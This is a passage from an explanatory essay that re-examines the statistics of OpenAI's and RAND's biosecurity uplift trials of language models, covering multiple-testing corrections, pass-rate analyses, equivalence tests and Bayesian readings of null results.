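Those limits apply to each person's average over the five tasks. OpenAI's main tests took one task at a time, and a score on one task is noisier than an average of five. How much noisier depends on whether people who do well on one task also do well on the others. If r is the typical correlation between a person's scores on two tasks, and the tasks vary equally,

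SD of the average = SD of one task × √((1 + 4r)/5)

If a participant's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3, their average varies about two thirds as much as a single score. An expert cohort that could detect a 1.3-point effect on the average could then detect only effects of about 2 points or more on a single task. OpenAI collected 250 answers from each cohort, but testing them one task at a time, in groups of 50, lost much of the precision that averaging would have provided.

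The scoring rule may have added to the noise, because it let small slips produce large score differences between people of similar ability. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for more advanced ones, since in practice the first failure would prevent the rest. Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

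### One pass against four

To see whether the gains in accuracy mattered in practice, OpenAI also counted how many participants passed each task. In principle only a score of 10 meant success, but OpenAI considered scores near 10 worrying too, so it chose 8 as its main pass mark. For almost every task, more people passed with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

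The experts' formulation task shows how little such counts can settle. According to Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who criticised OpenAI's statistics, one of the 25 experts with only the internet passed, compared with four of the 25 with GPT-4. He noted that this could be read as experts being four times more likely to succeed with the model.

OpenAI compared the counts with Barnard's exact test, which suits small numbers because it doesn't rely on a bell curve. The test assumes that both arms have the same true pass rate. For each possible value of that rate, it calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and the highest of these probabilities is the p-value. For one pass against four, the probability is highest at a shared pass rate of about 7%, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.12. Five passes with GPT-4 would have just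 missed significance, and six would have reached it, with 24% of the arm passing against 4%.

The observed pass rates were 4% and 16%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The ordinary formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with so few passes, so the calculation here uses Newcombe's method, which starts with a separate 95% interval for each arm. Those run from 0.7% to 19.5% without GPT-4 and from 6.4% to 34.7% with it. Combining them gives

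lower limit = 12 − √((16 − 6.4)² + (19.5 − 4)²) = −6 points

upper limit = 12 + √((34.7 − 16)² + (4 − 0.7)²) = +31 points

The data are compatible with GPT-4 slightly reducing the share of experts who pass, or with it helping almost a third more of them pass. The fourfold ratio is just as uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.5 to 33. Marcus was right that the result deserved a follow-up, but "four times" shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much GPT-4 helps.

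How many people would a follow-up need? If the true pass rates were 4% and 16%, a two-sided test with 80% power would require

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.12² ≈ 94 people per group

which is almost four times as many as OpenAI had. The rates are only guesses based on five passes, so the answer is rough. With 25 per group and a true pass rate of 4% on the internet alone, GPT-4 would have had to raise the rate to about a third for the trial to have 80% power. A model that tripled or quadrupled the number of experts who passed would probably have gone unnoticed.

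### The cost of turning scores into passes

Part of the problem is the pass mark itself. It puts a 7 in the same category as a 2, and an 8 in the same category as a 10, so the test can't use the differences within each category. Medical researchers call this a responder analysis when they divide patients into those who responded to a drug and those who didn't. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how many more patients it requires. Their model assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. For a true difference of half a standard deviation and 90% power, they found:

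| Pass mark, relative to the midpoint between the group averages | Pass rates | People per group, comparing averages | People per group, comparing pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 60% and 40% | 84 | 133 |
| 1 SD above | 23% and 11% | 84 | 197 |
| 2 SD above | 4% and 1% | 84 | 689 |

Comparing pass rates takes nearly 60% more people than comparing scores, even in the best case, where the pass mark is at the median. *Checking assumptions*, a paper about how health researchers analyse sex and gender, likens splitting a variable at its median to discarding 36% of the data. The loss grows as the pass mark moves towards either end of the distribution, because fewer people score close enough to it for the treatment to change their result.

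If scores follow a bell curve, a 4% pass rate puts OpenAI's pass mark 1.75 standard deviations above the average, and a 16% pass rate puts it 0.99 above. If both arms also had the same spread, the observed pass rates would correspond to a 0.76 standard deviation difference in average scores. A trial comparing averages could detect that difference with fewer than 30 people per group, instead of the 94 needed to compare pass rates. OpenAI's scores may not follow a bell curve, given the scoring rule, so the exact reduction in sample size is uncertain.

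OpenAI also tried pass marks of 9 and 10, which worked even less well than 8. Except on the ideation task, too few people reached them for the results to be useful. This is awkward for a safety test, since a score of 10 indicates success. A pass mark of 7 gave results similar to those for 8.

OpenAI recovered some of the lost information by comparing how many of the five tasks each person passed. Among experts, the differences at pass marks of 7 and 8 were "moderately large" but not significant. A difference of that size can still miss significance because, with 25 people per arm, even an uncorrected one-sided test requires an observed difference of at least 0.47 standard deviations, which is close to a conventional "medium" effect.

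Pass rates can, however, reveal an effect that averages might miss. Snapinn and Jiang describe a treatment that helps some patients and harms others, so that more people pass even though the average stays the same. A language model could do something similar if it misled some users but gave a few capable ones the help they needed. The few who succeeded would be the main biosecurity concern.

Snapinn and Jiang recommend testing for an effect on whichever scale has the most power, usually the original scores, and then looking at pass rates under several definitions of passing to judge whether the effect matters. They warn that a significant difference in pass rates shows only that the difference isn't zero, however high the pass mark is. So even a significant Barnard's test wouldn't have settled OpenAI's question of whether the uplift was meaningful in practice.

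OpenAI used pass rates again when it tested a later model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes experts and novices answering questions about the same five stages with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse. It plots the pass rates, but the text doesn't give the number of people in each arm, which readers would need to calculate how large an effect the comparison could detect.

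## Did correcting for multiple tests hide an effect in OpenAI's data?

The correction made any effect much harder to find. With the corrected cut-off, the trial probably had less than a one in ten chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit on any single task. OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had been the only result tested. But OpenAI didn't name total accuracy as the trial's main outcome in its report, and choosing it after seeing the data brings back the risk of false positives that the correction is meant to reduce.

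### Fifty tests and a stricter cut-off

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each of its five measures, on each of the five tasks, in both cohorts. That would make 50 tests (5 × 5 × 2), though OpenAI doesn't state the number.

With that many tests, some will probably come out significant by chance. If GPT-4 had no effect on anything, 50 tests at the usual 0.05 cut-off would produce 2.5 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Drug trials have the same problem. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, a trial with ten independent outcomes has about a 22% chance of wrongly showing a benefit on at least one of them, even if the chance for each is only 2.5%. The chance of at least one false positive can be lower when outcomes are correlated, as OpenAI's probably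 were, since the same people did all five tasks.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests, so for 50 tests a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.05/50 = 0.001. It is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015), a note on the term's history, credits Olive Jean Dunn with the method. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 50 × 0.001 = 5%. This holds however the tests are related, but when they are strongly correlated the correction is stricter than necessary.

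OpenAI repeated the procedure with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, and again no difference passed the corrected cut-off. The finding therefore didn't depend on scores following a bell curve, but the cut-off could still have been too strict.

The cost of the correction follows from the formula for the minimum detectable effect. For a one-sided test, a cut-off of 0.001 lies 3.09 standard errors above zero instead of 1.645. Adding 0.84 for 80% power gives 3.93, and multiplying by the standard error of 0.283 standard deviations gives 1.11. The t-distribution raises this to 1.17. Because OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it corrected for, the table includes some smaller possibilities:

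| Tests corrected for | Cut-off | Minimum detectable effect (recomputed) | Power for a 0.5 SD effect | Power for a 0.8 SD effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.05 | 0.71 SD | 54% | 87% |
| 5 (accuracy, one cohort) | 0.01 | 0.92 SD | 27% | 66% |
| 10 (accuracy, both cohorts) | 0.005 | 1.00 SD | 19% | 56% |
| 25 (all measures, one cohort) | 0.002 | 1.10 SD | 12% | 43% |
| 50 (all measures, both cohorts) | 0.001 | 1.17 SD | 8% | 34% |

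These figures are for one test on one task. If GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by half a standard deviation on all five tasks, the chance that at least one of the five tests would pass the 0.001 cut-off would still be at most about a third. OpenAI would have needed about 63 people per arm instead of 25 to bring the minimum detectable effect back down to 0.71.

Thirty of the 50 tests measured innovation, time and difficulty, which have less bearing on whether an attacker would get the steps right. Correcting only for the 20 tests of accuracy and completeness would have set the significance cut-off at 0.0025. Under a Bonferroni correction, every extra measure makes a real gain in accuracy harder to detect, so a developer that measures more things is more likely to get a reassuring result, whether or not it intends to.

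### What footnote C implies

In footnote C, OpenAI doesn't specify which cohort its admission about total accuracy refers to. It most naturally refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, though it could also refer to a test of both cohorts together. It almost certainly doesn't refer to the students' gain of 0.25 points, which would be significant only if the standard deviation of students' average scores were as small as about half a point on a 10-point scale.

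If the footnote means the experts, it limits their confidence interval. When a gain is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the lower end of its 90% interval is above zero. The experts' interval is symmetric around 0.88, so its upper end must be below 1.76, and their true gain is likely between 0 and about 1.8 points. The same reasoning gives 0 to about 1.1 points for the two cohorts combined.

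The interval could be narrower than this. The footnote implies that the gain's p-value was above the corrected cut-off. If that cut-off was 0.001, the standard error was at least 0.27 points, and the narrowest 90% interval runs from 0.43 to 1.33. The p-value could then be anywhere from 0.001, which would be strong evidence that GPT-4 helped experts, to 0.05, which would be weak evidence. Even without a correction, OpenAI's one-sided cut-off is more lenient than is usual in medicine. The FDA gives 0.025 as the most common level for one-sided tests, and the gain in accuracy might not have met it.

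Walsh wrote that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without the correction. This claim is broader than the footnote, which covers only total accuracy and does not show whether any single-task result would also have been significant.

A result on a single task was less likely to be significant than a result on the five-task average, because scores on one task are noisier. If scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3 and GPT-4 raises accuracy by half a standard deviation on every task, an uncorrected test has 54% power on one task and 84% on the average. With the 0.001 cut-off, power falls to 8% on one task and 29% on the average.

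### Marcus's critique

Marcus argues that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He describes it as a guard against "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher makes many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever looks interesting. He says OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate. Averaging the accuracy scores and running a simple t-test would answer it, and footnote C implies that the result would be significant. He calls the analysis the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of running many tests until something looks significant, and assumes OpenAI did it by accident.

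This is a strong argument. The summary of OpenAI's report is about accuracy, the results section begins with accuracy, and only an accuracy score of 10 counts as completing a task. Few readers would have objected if OpenAI had announced total accuracy as its main outcome before the trial. The evidence on accuracy should probably not count for less just because OpenAI also asked participants how difficult they found the tasks.

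Marcus's second argument is weaker. In the analysis of pass marks, on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Five coin flips have only a 1 in 32 chance (3%) of all coming up tails, so Marcus considers the pattern significant "even by that crude measure".

Coin flips are independent, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance put a few more capable biologists in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task. The probability of a clean sweep with no true effect then depends on how strongly results on different tasks are correlated:

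| Correlation between tasks | Chance that the GPT-4 arm leads on all five (recomputed) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 17% |

These figures hold if the differences follow a bell curve and there are no ties. A correlation of just 0.1 between tasks is enough to raise the p-value above the usual 5% cut-off, and people who are good at one research task are usually better than average at others. Marcus also focused on the experts after seeing that few students passed. Even if the tasks were independent, the chance that at least one of two cohorts would show uplift on every task by luck is 6%.

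The same problem affects a prediction that Marcus quotes from an academic friend. The friend expected an ANCOVA, a method that compares group averages while adjusting for other variables, to show a "massively significant" effect because nine of the ten comparisons between arms pointed the same way. But the direction of a difference doesn't show its size, and the ten comparisons come from only two sets of people. Including the students would probably weaken the evidence. If scores vary equally in both cohorts, a t-test on all 100 participants gives a t-value about 9% smaller than a test on the experts alone, because the students gained so little. An ANCOVA could offset this only if its adjustment variables explained much of the variation in scores.

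A t-test on total accuracy avoids the problem of correlated tasks because each person contributes a single number. It is better evidence than the coin flips, and Marcus's case would have been stronger if he had relied on it alone. He also complained that OpenAI reported neither a p-value nor the test it used. OpenAI's appendix does name the tests, but he is right that the footnote should have given a p-value.

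### The case for correcting

Marcus supports his view with a review that says Bonferroni should not be applied "routinely". He doesn't name it, but the wording matches *When to use the Bonferroni correction* (2014), a survey of practice in optometry journals. It advises researchers to consider the correction when they want a single test of whether all the null hypotheses are true, when avoiding false positives is imperative, and when they run many tests "without preplanned hypotheses". The second condition supports Marcus's view, because OpenAI had more reason to worry about false negatives than false positives. The third supports OpenAI's choice, because the company ran many tests and its report mentions no analysis plan from before the trial.

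Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, defends corrections more generally. Frane criticises the 2014 review for repeating the false claim that a Bonferroni correction can show only that some difference exists among many, without showing which. In fact, each test that passes the corrected cut-off supports a conclusion about that particular comparison. Frane also sees no scientific basis for the common view that planned tests need no correction. If a drug could win approval by succeeding on any one of five independent outcomes, a useless drug would have a 23% chance of approval, even if the company had listed all five in advance.

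Marcus wants one test, not five uncorrected ones, so that argument is less of a problem for him than it looks. Frane himself doubts that any competent statistician would correct a main confirmatory test just because the study also includes descriptive follow-up tests. If total accuracy was the main test, most of OpenAI's other comparisons could have been follow-ups.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the test of total accuracy was planned in advance. Someone looking for an effect could have chosen total completeness instead, or the number of tasks passed, and could have tested the experts, the students or everyone together. Choosing the best result from total accuracy and total completeness in the two cohorts would give up to a 19% chance of a false positive if the four tests were independent. Frane notes that when researchers plan no specific tests, the number they could have run cannot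 be determined, so correcting for the tests they did run cannot fully solve the problem. This applies to both OpenAI's correction for 50 tests and Marcus's single test.

The choice wasn't arbitrary here, however, because OpenAI itself singled out total accuracy in the footnote, and accuracy is the measure most closely tied to the trial's purpose. OpenAI's incentives also differed from a drug company's. A drug company usually hopes for a significant result, so regulators insist on corrections to stop it from finding one by luck. OpenAI was testing its own product for danger, and a non-significant result was the convenient one. So a strict correction, which protects the public from the sponsor's bias in a drug trial, can reinforce that bias in an uplift trial.

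### Alternatives to Bonferroni

The best-known improvement on the Bonferroni correction would not have made any of OpenAI's results significant. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proposed sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxing the cut-off at each step. With 50 tests, the smallest p-value must be at or below 0.05/50, the next at or below 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. This gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never has less power. In Holm's example of ten tests, which includes four very large effects and two moderate ones, the chance of detecting both moderate effects rises from 44% to 57%. But the first step uses the same cut-off as Bonferroni, and none of OpenAI's results passed it, so Holm's procedure would have stopped there.

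OpenAI would have gained far more by naming its main outcome in advance. It could have made total accuracy the main outcome in each cohort and treated everything else as exploratory. Correcting for those two tests gives a cut-off of 0.025 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.81 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for a single test and 1.17 for 50. An average over five tasks would also vary less than a score on one task, so the detectable effect in points would be even smaller. If OpenAI cared mainly about the experts, who had the version of GPT-4 without refusals, it could have tested for an effect in experts first, at a cut-off of 0.05, and in students only if the expert result was significant. This limits false positives without any correction, as long as the order is fixed beforehand.

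A mixed model could instead analyse all 250 answers from a cohort at once, estimating a single average uplift across the tasks while accounting for each person having given five of the answers. When everyone completes every task, a simple mixed model gives the same test of the average uplift as a t-test on each person's average score. Only two of OpenAI's 100 participants failed to finish in time, so the result would have been very close to the one in footnote C. A mixed model can also estimate differences in uplift between tasks, but not precisely with 25 people per arm.

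Later trials have used several of these methods. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the statistical methods of earlier uplift studies alongside its own. Arora and colleagues used a mixed model in a 2026 study of 57 novices doing biology tasks on computers. Hong and colleagues preregistered their 2026 laboratory trial of 153 novices by publicly recording their plan before collecting data.

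Gupta and colleagues, who ran their trial for Amazon, kept the Bonferroni correction. They had 527 participants across four types of weapon, and for each type they compared 35 to 49 plans made with a model from the start against about 90 made without one. They still found uplift for one type, so a larger trial can find uplift even with the correction. They also required a gain to be at least 10% of the measure's scale and to appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Each of these conditions reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real effect. If the true gain were exactly 10% of the scale, the observed gain would fall short about half the time, however many people took part.

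### Choosing a cut-off when false negatives are costly

OpenAI thought false negatives might be worse than false positives because it wanted the trial to work as a "tripwire" that would signal when a model had become dangerous, and missed effects make a tripwire less reliable. Yet it judged its results using a correction that reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about priorities in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They argue that uplift studies should treat missing a real effect as a greater concern than a false positive, and so be lenient about multiple tests, because strict corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". Similar reasoning appears outside AI research. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, an analysis of death records, cites work suggesting that corrections can be counterproductive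 when a hypothesis is well targeted and a false negative is dangerous, and gives the example of an airport metal detector. It also acknowledges that statisticians have no clear consensus on when to correct.

A simple calculation shows what OpenAI's choice of cut-off implies. Suppose that, before the trial, GPT-4 was equally likely to provide no uplift or to raise experts' scores by 0.8 standard deviations, and that OpenAI ran a single test with 25 people per arm. A cut-off of 0.05 would give a false alarm for 5% of useless models and miss 13% of helpful ones. A cut-off of 0.001 would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss 66% of helpful models. The stricter cut-off therefore avoids about 5 false alarms per 100 useless models but adds 53 misses per 100 helpful ones. That is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least 11 times as much harm as a miss, whereas OpenAI believed that a miss does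 more harm.

If a miss were ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the best cut-off under the same assumptions would be about 0.27. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, it would be about 0.66, which means raising the alarm even if the GPT-4 arm did slightly worse. A cut-off that lenient would be useless as a warning system. These numbers depend on guesses about how harmful each kind of error is and how likely an effect was to begin with. The only way to reduce both kinds of error at once is to recruit more people.

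Frane makes the same point in defence of corrections. He says researchers should limit false negatives by using a large enough sample, and that when this isn't feasible they should make no claims until a larger study has confirmed the trend. Marcus rejects the correction but also calls for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to call OpenAI's result significant, but agree that a larger study should come next. If a false positive leads only to a second trial, it does much less harm than one that stops a company from releasing its model, which makes a lenient cut-off easier to justify in a first trial.

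Readers could also judge the evidence for themselves if researchers reported more of it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing p-values with and without the correction, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals.

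## When does a null result show that any effect is small?

A null result shows that an effect is small if the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. RAND's data exclude an average uplift above about 0.6 viability points across its two models. For LLM A alone, they exclude only an uplift above about 1.6 points. OpenAI's data don't exclude an uplift as large as the 0.88 points its experts gained. Neither organisation ran this kind of test, so these limits are recomputed from published results.

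### Absence of evidence

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to doctors calling non-significant trials "negative". The word implies that a trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to find one. In one of their examples, researchers comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, recruited 100, and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, no better than the chance of a false positive. Its confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

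Such mistakes can delay good treatments. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland say the non-significant results long delayed recognition of the main drug's value.

They were more worried about public health, where people often cite a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing. One of their examples was the possible spread of mad cow disease from cattle to people. Seven months after the article appeared, the British government announced that this had probably happened.

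Researchers still often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. Marcus makes the same objection to OpenAI's trial, saying that no one can prove a null hypothesis and that groups of 25 certainly don't show the absence of an important effect. He is right that no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero. But a trial can show that an effect is smaller than a stated size, which is usually all a safety evaluator needs.

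### The two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the equivalence margin, so researchers need evidence to conclude that the effect is small. A small, noisy trial will probably fail both tests, but only failing the ordinary test looks reassuring.

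The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, recommended it for deciding whether two versions of a drug deliver the same amount to the bloodstream. Lakens illustrates it with a psychology experiment. An earlier study had found that people judged moral lapses more harshly after seeing organic food. In a replication with 184 people, the control group averaged 5.25 on a 7-point scale and the organic food group 5.22. The test has five steps:

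1. Set the limits. The replicators chose −0.384 and +0.384 points, based on what the original study could have detected.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference. With a standard deviation of 0.894 and groups of 95 and 89, it is 0.132 points.
3. Test the lower limit. The observed difference of 0.03 is 0.414 points above it, or 3.1 standard errors, so p = 0.001.
4. Test the upper limit. The difference is 0.354 points below it, or 2.7 standard errors, so p = 0.004.
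5. Conclude that the effect is within the limits only if both tests are significant. The larger p-value, here 0.004, is the result of the whole procedure.

Each test has to succeed separately. Schuirmann criticises a rival method that subtracted one p-value from the other. A study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 fails both tests, but under the rival method its p-value would be 0.04, which would count as equivalence. Schuirmann writes that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that it should have no chance of showing equivalence.

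The procedure gives the same answer as a 90% confidence interval. In a large sample, the test of the upper limit is significant at the 5% level when

(upper limit − estimate) / standard error ≥ 1.645

which rearranges to

estimate + 1.645 × standard error ≤ upper limit

The left side is the upper end of the 90% interval. The same steps show that the lower test is significant when the lower end of the interval is above the lower limit. Both tests are therefore significant exactly when the whole 90% interval lies within the limits. In the organic food example, that interval runs from −0.19 to +0.25. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side. The overall error rate is still at most 5%, since the true effect can't be above the upper limit and below the lower limit at the same time.

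### Why power is a poor substitute

Before equivalence tests became standard, drug researchers often used what Schuirmann calls the "power approach". They declared two drugs equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. Readers might reason similarly from RAND's statement that its sample could have detected a change of "approximately 1.0" points, and conclude that the effect must be smaller than one point because the trial found no significant effect.

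Schuirmann shows that the power approach can penalise precision. Suppose the margin is 20 units and a study with 10 degrees of freedom, about the same as RAND's, finds a difference of 10. Under the power approach, the study shows equivalence if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the difference is then significant. The two one-sided tests sensibly reverse these results. With a standard error of 6, the 90% interval extends to 20.9, beyond the margin, so the study fails. With a standard error of 2, the interval extends only to 13.6, so the study passes.

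RAND's trial wouldn't have met the 80% requirement, since its power to detect a one-point effect was 50% at best. Its data do exclude an average uplift of one point, but only because plans made with a model scored slightly worse. If those plans had scored half a point better with the same spread, the result would still have been non-significant and the "approximately 1.0" figure would have been unchanged, but the upper end of the 90% interval would have been 1.3 points.

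### Why a safety claim needs only the upper limit

A generic drug should be neither much weaker nor much stronger than the original, so its manufacturer has to test both limits. A safety evaluator needs to know only that a model doesn't help attackers too much, and can still offer reassurance if the model makes their plans much worse.

Medicine has a one-sided version for this purpose, called a non-inferiority test. It is usually used to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also describes using it to show "non-inferior safety", meaning that a treatment doesn't raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. Similarly, an uplift trial aims to show that AI access doesn't improve attackers' performance by an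 unacceptable amount.

With limits of −1.0 and +1.0, RAND's pooled result narrowly fails the two-sided procedure (p = 0.06), even though it easily passes the test of the upper limit (p = 0.01). It fails the lower test because the data don't rule out that models lowered scores by more than a point.

For a one-sided test at the same cut-off, the minimum detectable effect is also the smallest uplift that a trial has an 80% chance of excluding if the model gives no uplift. For one OpenAI cohort, that is 0.71 standard deviations. A trial needs more people to exclude effects in both directions. According to Lakens, showing that an effect lies within half a standard deviation of zero takes about 70 people per group for 80% power, even if the true effect is exactly zero. Testing only the upper limit takes about 50.

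The European Medicines Agency applies a stricter standard than Schuirmann and Lakens. It typically expects a 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. By that standard, RAND's upper limit is 0.8 points. The calculations below use the more lenient 5%, which matches OpenAI's one-sided cut-off before correction.

### The four possible outcomes

An ordinary test and an equivalence test answer different questions, so a trial can pass either, both or neither. The library from the first section illustrates all four outcomes. Assume that it considers any change of less than 10 points in either direction too small to matter:

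| Outcome | Volunteers per arm | Observed gap | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant, equivalent | 32 | 1 point | −7.2 to 9.2 | −8.8 to 10.8 |
| Not significant, not equivalent | 32 | 6 points | −2.2 to 14.2 | −3.8 to 15.8 |
| Significant, not equivalent | 32 | 14 points | 5.8 to 22.2 | 4.2 to 23.8 |
| Significant, equivalent | 512 | 6 points | 3.9 to 8.1 | 3.5 to 8.5 |

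Only the null result in the first row shows that the effect is small. The second row is the library's original trial. Lakens calls this kind of outcome "undetermined" because the chatbot might do nothing or might add 14 points. In the third row, the chatbot helps and may help a lot. In the fourth, it helps, but by less than the library cares about.

The second and fourth rows have the same observed gap, so the number of volunteers can determine whether a 6-point gap is inconclusive or clearly small. Walsh noted that the differences in the RAND and OpenAI trials could have been significant with many more participants. That is true, but a significant result in OpenAI's trial would have shown that GPT-4 helped, while a significant decrease of 0.22 points in RAND's would have shown that the models made plans worse.

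### RAND's trial at several margins

Mouton and colleagues didn't set a margin, so the table shows results for several, none of which is a recommendation. Each p-value is for the upper limit only. A value of 0.05 or less means the data exclude an uplift as large as the margin.

| Margin (viability points) | Both models pooled | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | under 0.01 |
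| 1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| 2.0 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Smallest margin met | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The pooled estimate of −0.22 is 1.22 points below a margin of 1.0. With a standard error of 0.457, that is 2.68 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. At a margin of 0.5, the distance is 0.72 points, or 1.58 standard errors, and p = 0.07.

The pooled result looks reassuring mainly because of LLM B. Even if the two models' average uplift is at most 0.6 points, one could provide 1.2 points if the other provided none. To support the claim that *neither* model provides much uplift, both must pass separately, just as the two one-sided tests must both succeed. The result therefore depends on the larger p-value. At a margin of one point, the larger p-value is LLM A's 0.13, so RAND's data don't support the claim.

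The trial also had limited power to show that any effect was small. If the models had no effect, the trial had about a 50% to 65% chance of ruling out an average uplift of one point, and about a 25% chance of ruling out half a point.

The "smallest margin met" should be read with some caution, because someone who saw RAND's result first could choose a margin of 0.7 and report that the trial met it. The European Medicines Agency says that conclusions should typically rest on a margin specified in advance, not on the observed interval.

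### What four cells per group cannot check

These limits depend on assumptions that RAND's data are too few to test, including how much plans' scores vary. The standard deviation of the internet-only plans, 0.58, comes from four scores, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.2. If the true standard deviation is the same with and without a model, the pooled upper limit rises from 0.6 to 0.8 points.

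The second assumption is that scores follow a bell curve. The earlier permutation test doesn't need this assumption. To test a margin of one point, it can be run after subtracting one point from the score of every plan made with a model, which should remove the difference between the arms if the uplift is exactly one point. Only three of the 81 possible choices of internet-only plans have a total score at least as high as that of the real ones, so p = 3/81, or 0.04. At a margin of half a point, seven choices do, and p = 0.09. The smallest margin that passes is again about 0.6, so the pooled result doesn't seem to depend on the bell curve.

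This check is impossible for LLM A alone. Each of the four scenarios has only two plans to swap, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625, so no margin could pass at the 5% level, whatever the plans scored. The limit of 1.6 points relies entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

The permutation test assumes that a model adds the same number of points to every plan. RAND's data give little support for this. The average difference between plans with and without a model ranged from about −0.8 to +0.8 across the four scenarios. Each scenario had only one internet-only cell, so models may help in some scenarios and hurt in others, or some teams may just have been better. Even if the average uplift is below 0.6 points, the uplift in a particular scenario could be much larger.

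An equivalence test also can't tell whether a small difference reflects a useless model or a test on which no model could have helped.

### OpenAI's trial at several margins

OpenAI's experts had an observed gain of 0.88 points, so their result can't meet any smaller margin. Larger margins are harder to assess without the standard deviation of the scores. If footnote C refers to the experts, it implies that the upper end of their 90% interval is between 1.3 and 1.8 points. The table gives the corresponding ranges of p-values for average accuracy, and its student column assumes that students' scores varied as much as experts' did.

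| Margin (accuracy points) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.18 to 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 to 0.41 | under 0.01 to 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 to 0.12 | about 0.01 or less |
| 2.0 | 0.02 or less | under 0.01 |

For experts, the data clearly exclude only uplifts of about two points or more. For students, they exclude uplifts above a threshold somewhere between 0.7 and 1.1 points. The result for the standard GPT-4, with its safeguards, is more reassuring.

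OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" is a claim about an upper limit. To support it, OpenAI would have needed to say how many points count as mild and show that the interval for experts ended below that number. The observed gain of 0.88 might reasonably be called mild, but the upper end of the interval would have to be mild too.

Under the Bonferroni correction, measuring more outcomes made a reassuring result more likely. Equivalence tests would also reverse this effect. To show that GPT-4 provided little uplift on *any* of the five tasks, OpenAI would have had to pass an equivalence test on all five. Each additional task would then have made a reassuring result harder to obtain, and no correction would have been necessary.

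### Bayesian readings of a null result

None of these tests gives the probability that the uplift exceeds a margin. A p-value of 0.07 means that a result at least this favourable to safety would occur in 7% of trials if the uplift were exactly half a point. It doesn't mean there is a 7% chance that the uplift is more than half a point. To calculate that chance, an analyst needs Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of how plausible each effect size was before the trial:

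posterior probability ∝ prior probability × probability of the data given the effect

Take two readers of RAND's trial. A sceptic expects no uplift and a worried reader expects one point. Each expresses uncertainty as a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The table shows how likely each thinks it is that the uplift exceeds half a point:

| Reader | Before the trial | After, both models pooled | After, LLM A alone |
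|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (expects 0) | 16% | 4% | 13% |
| Worried reader (expects 1.0) | 84% | 38% | 69% |

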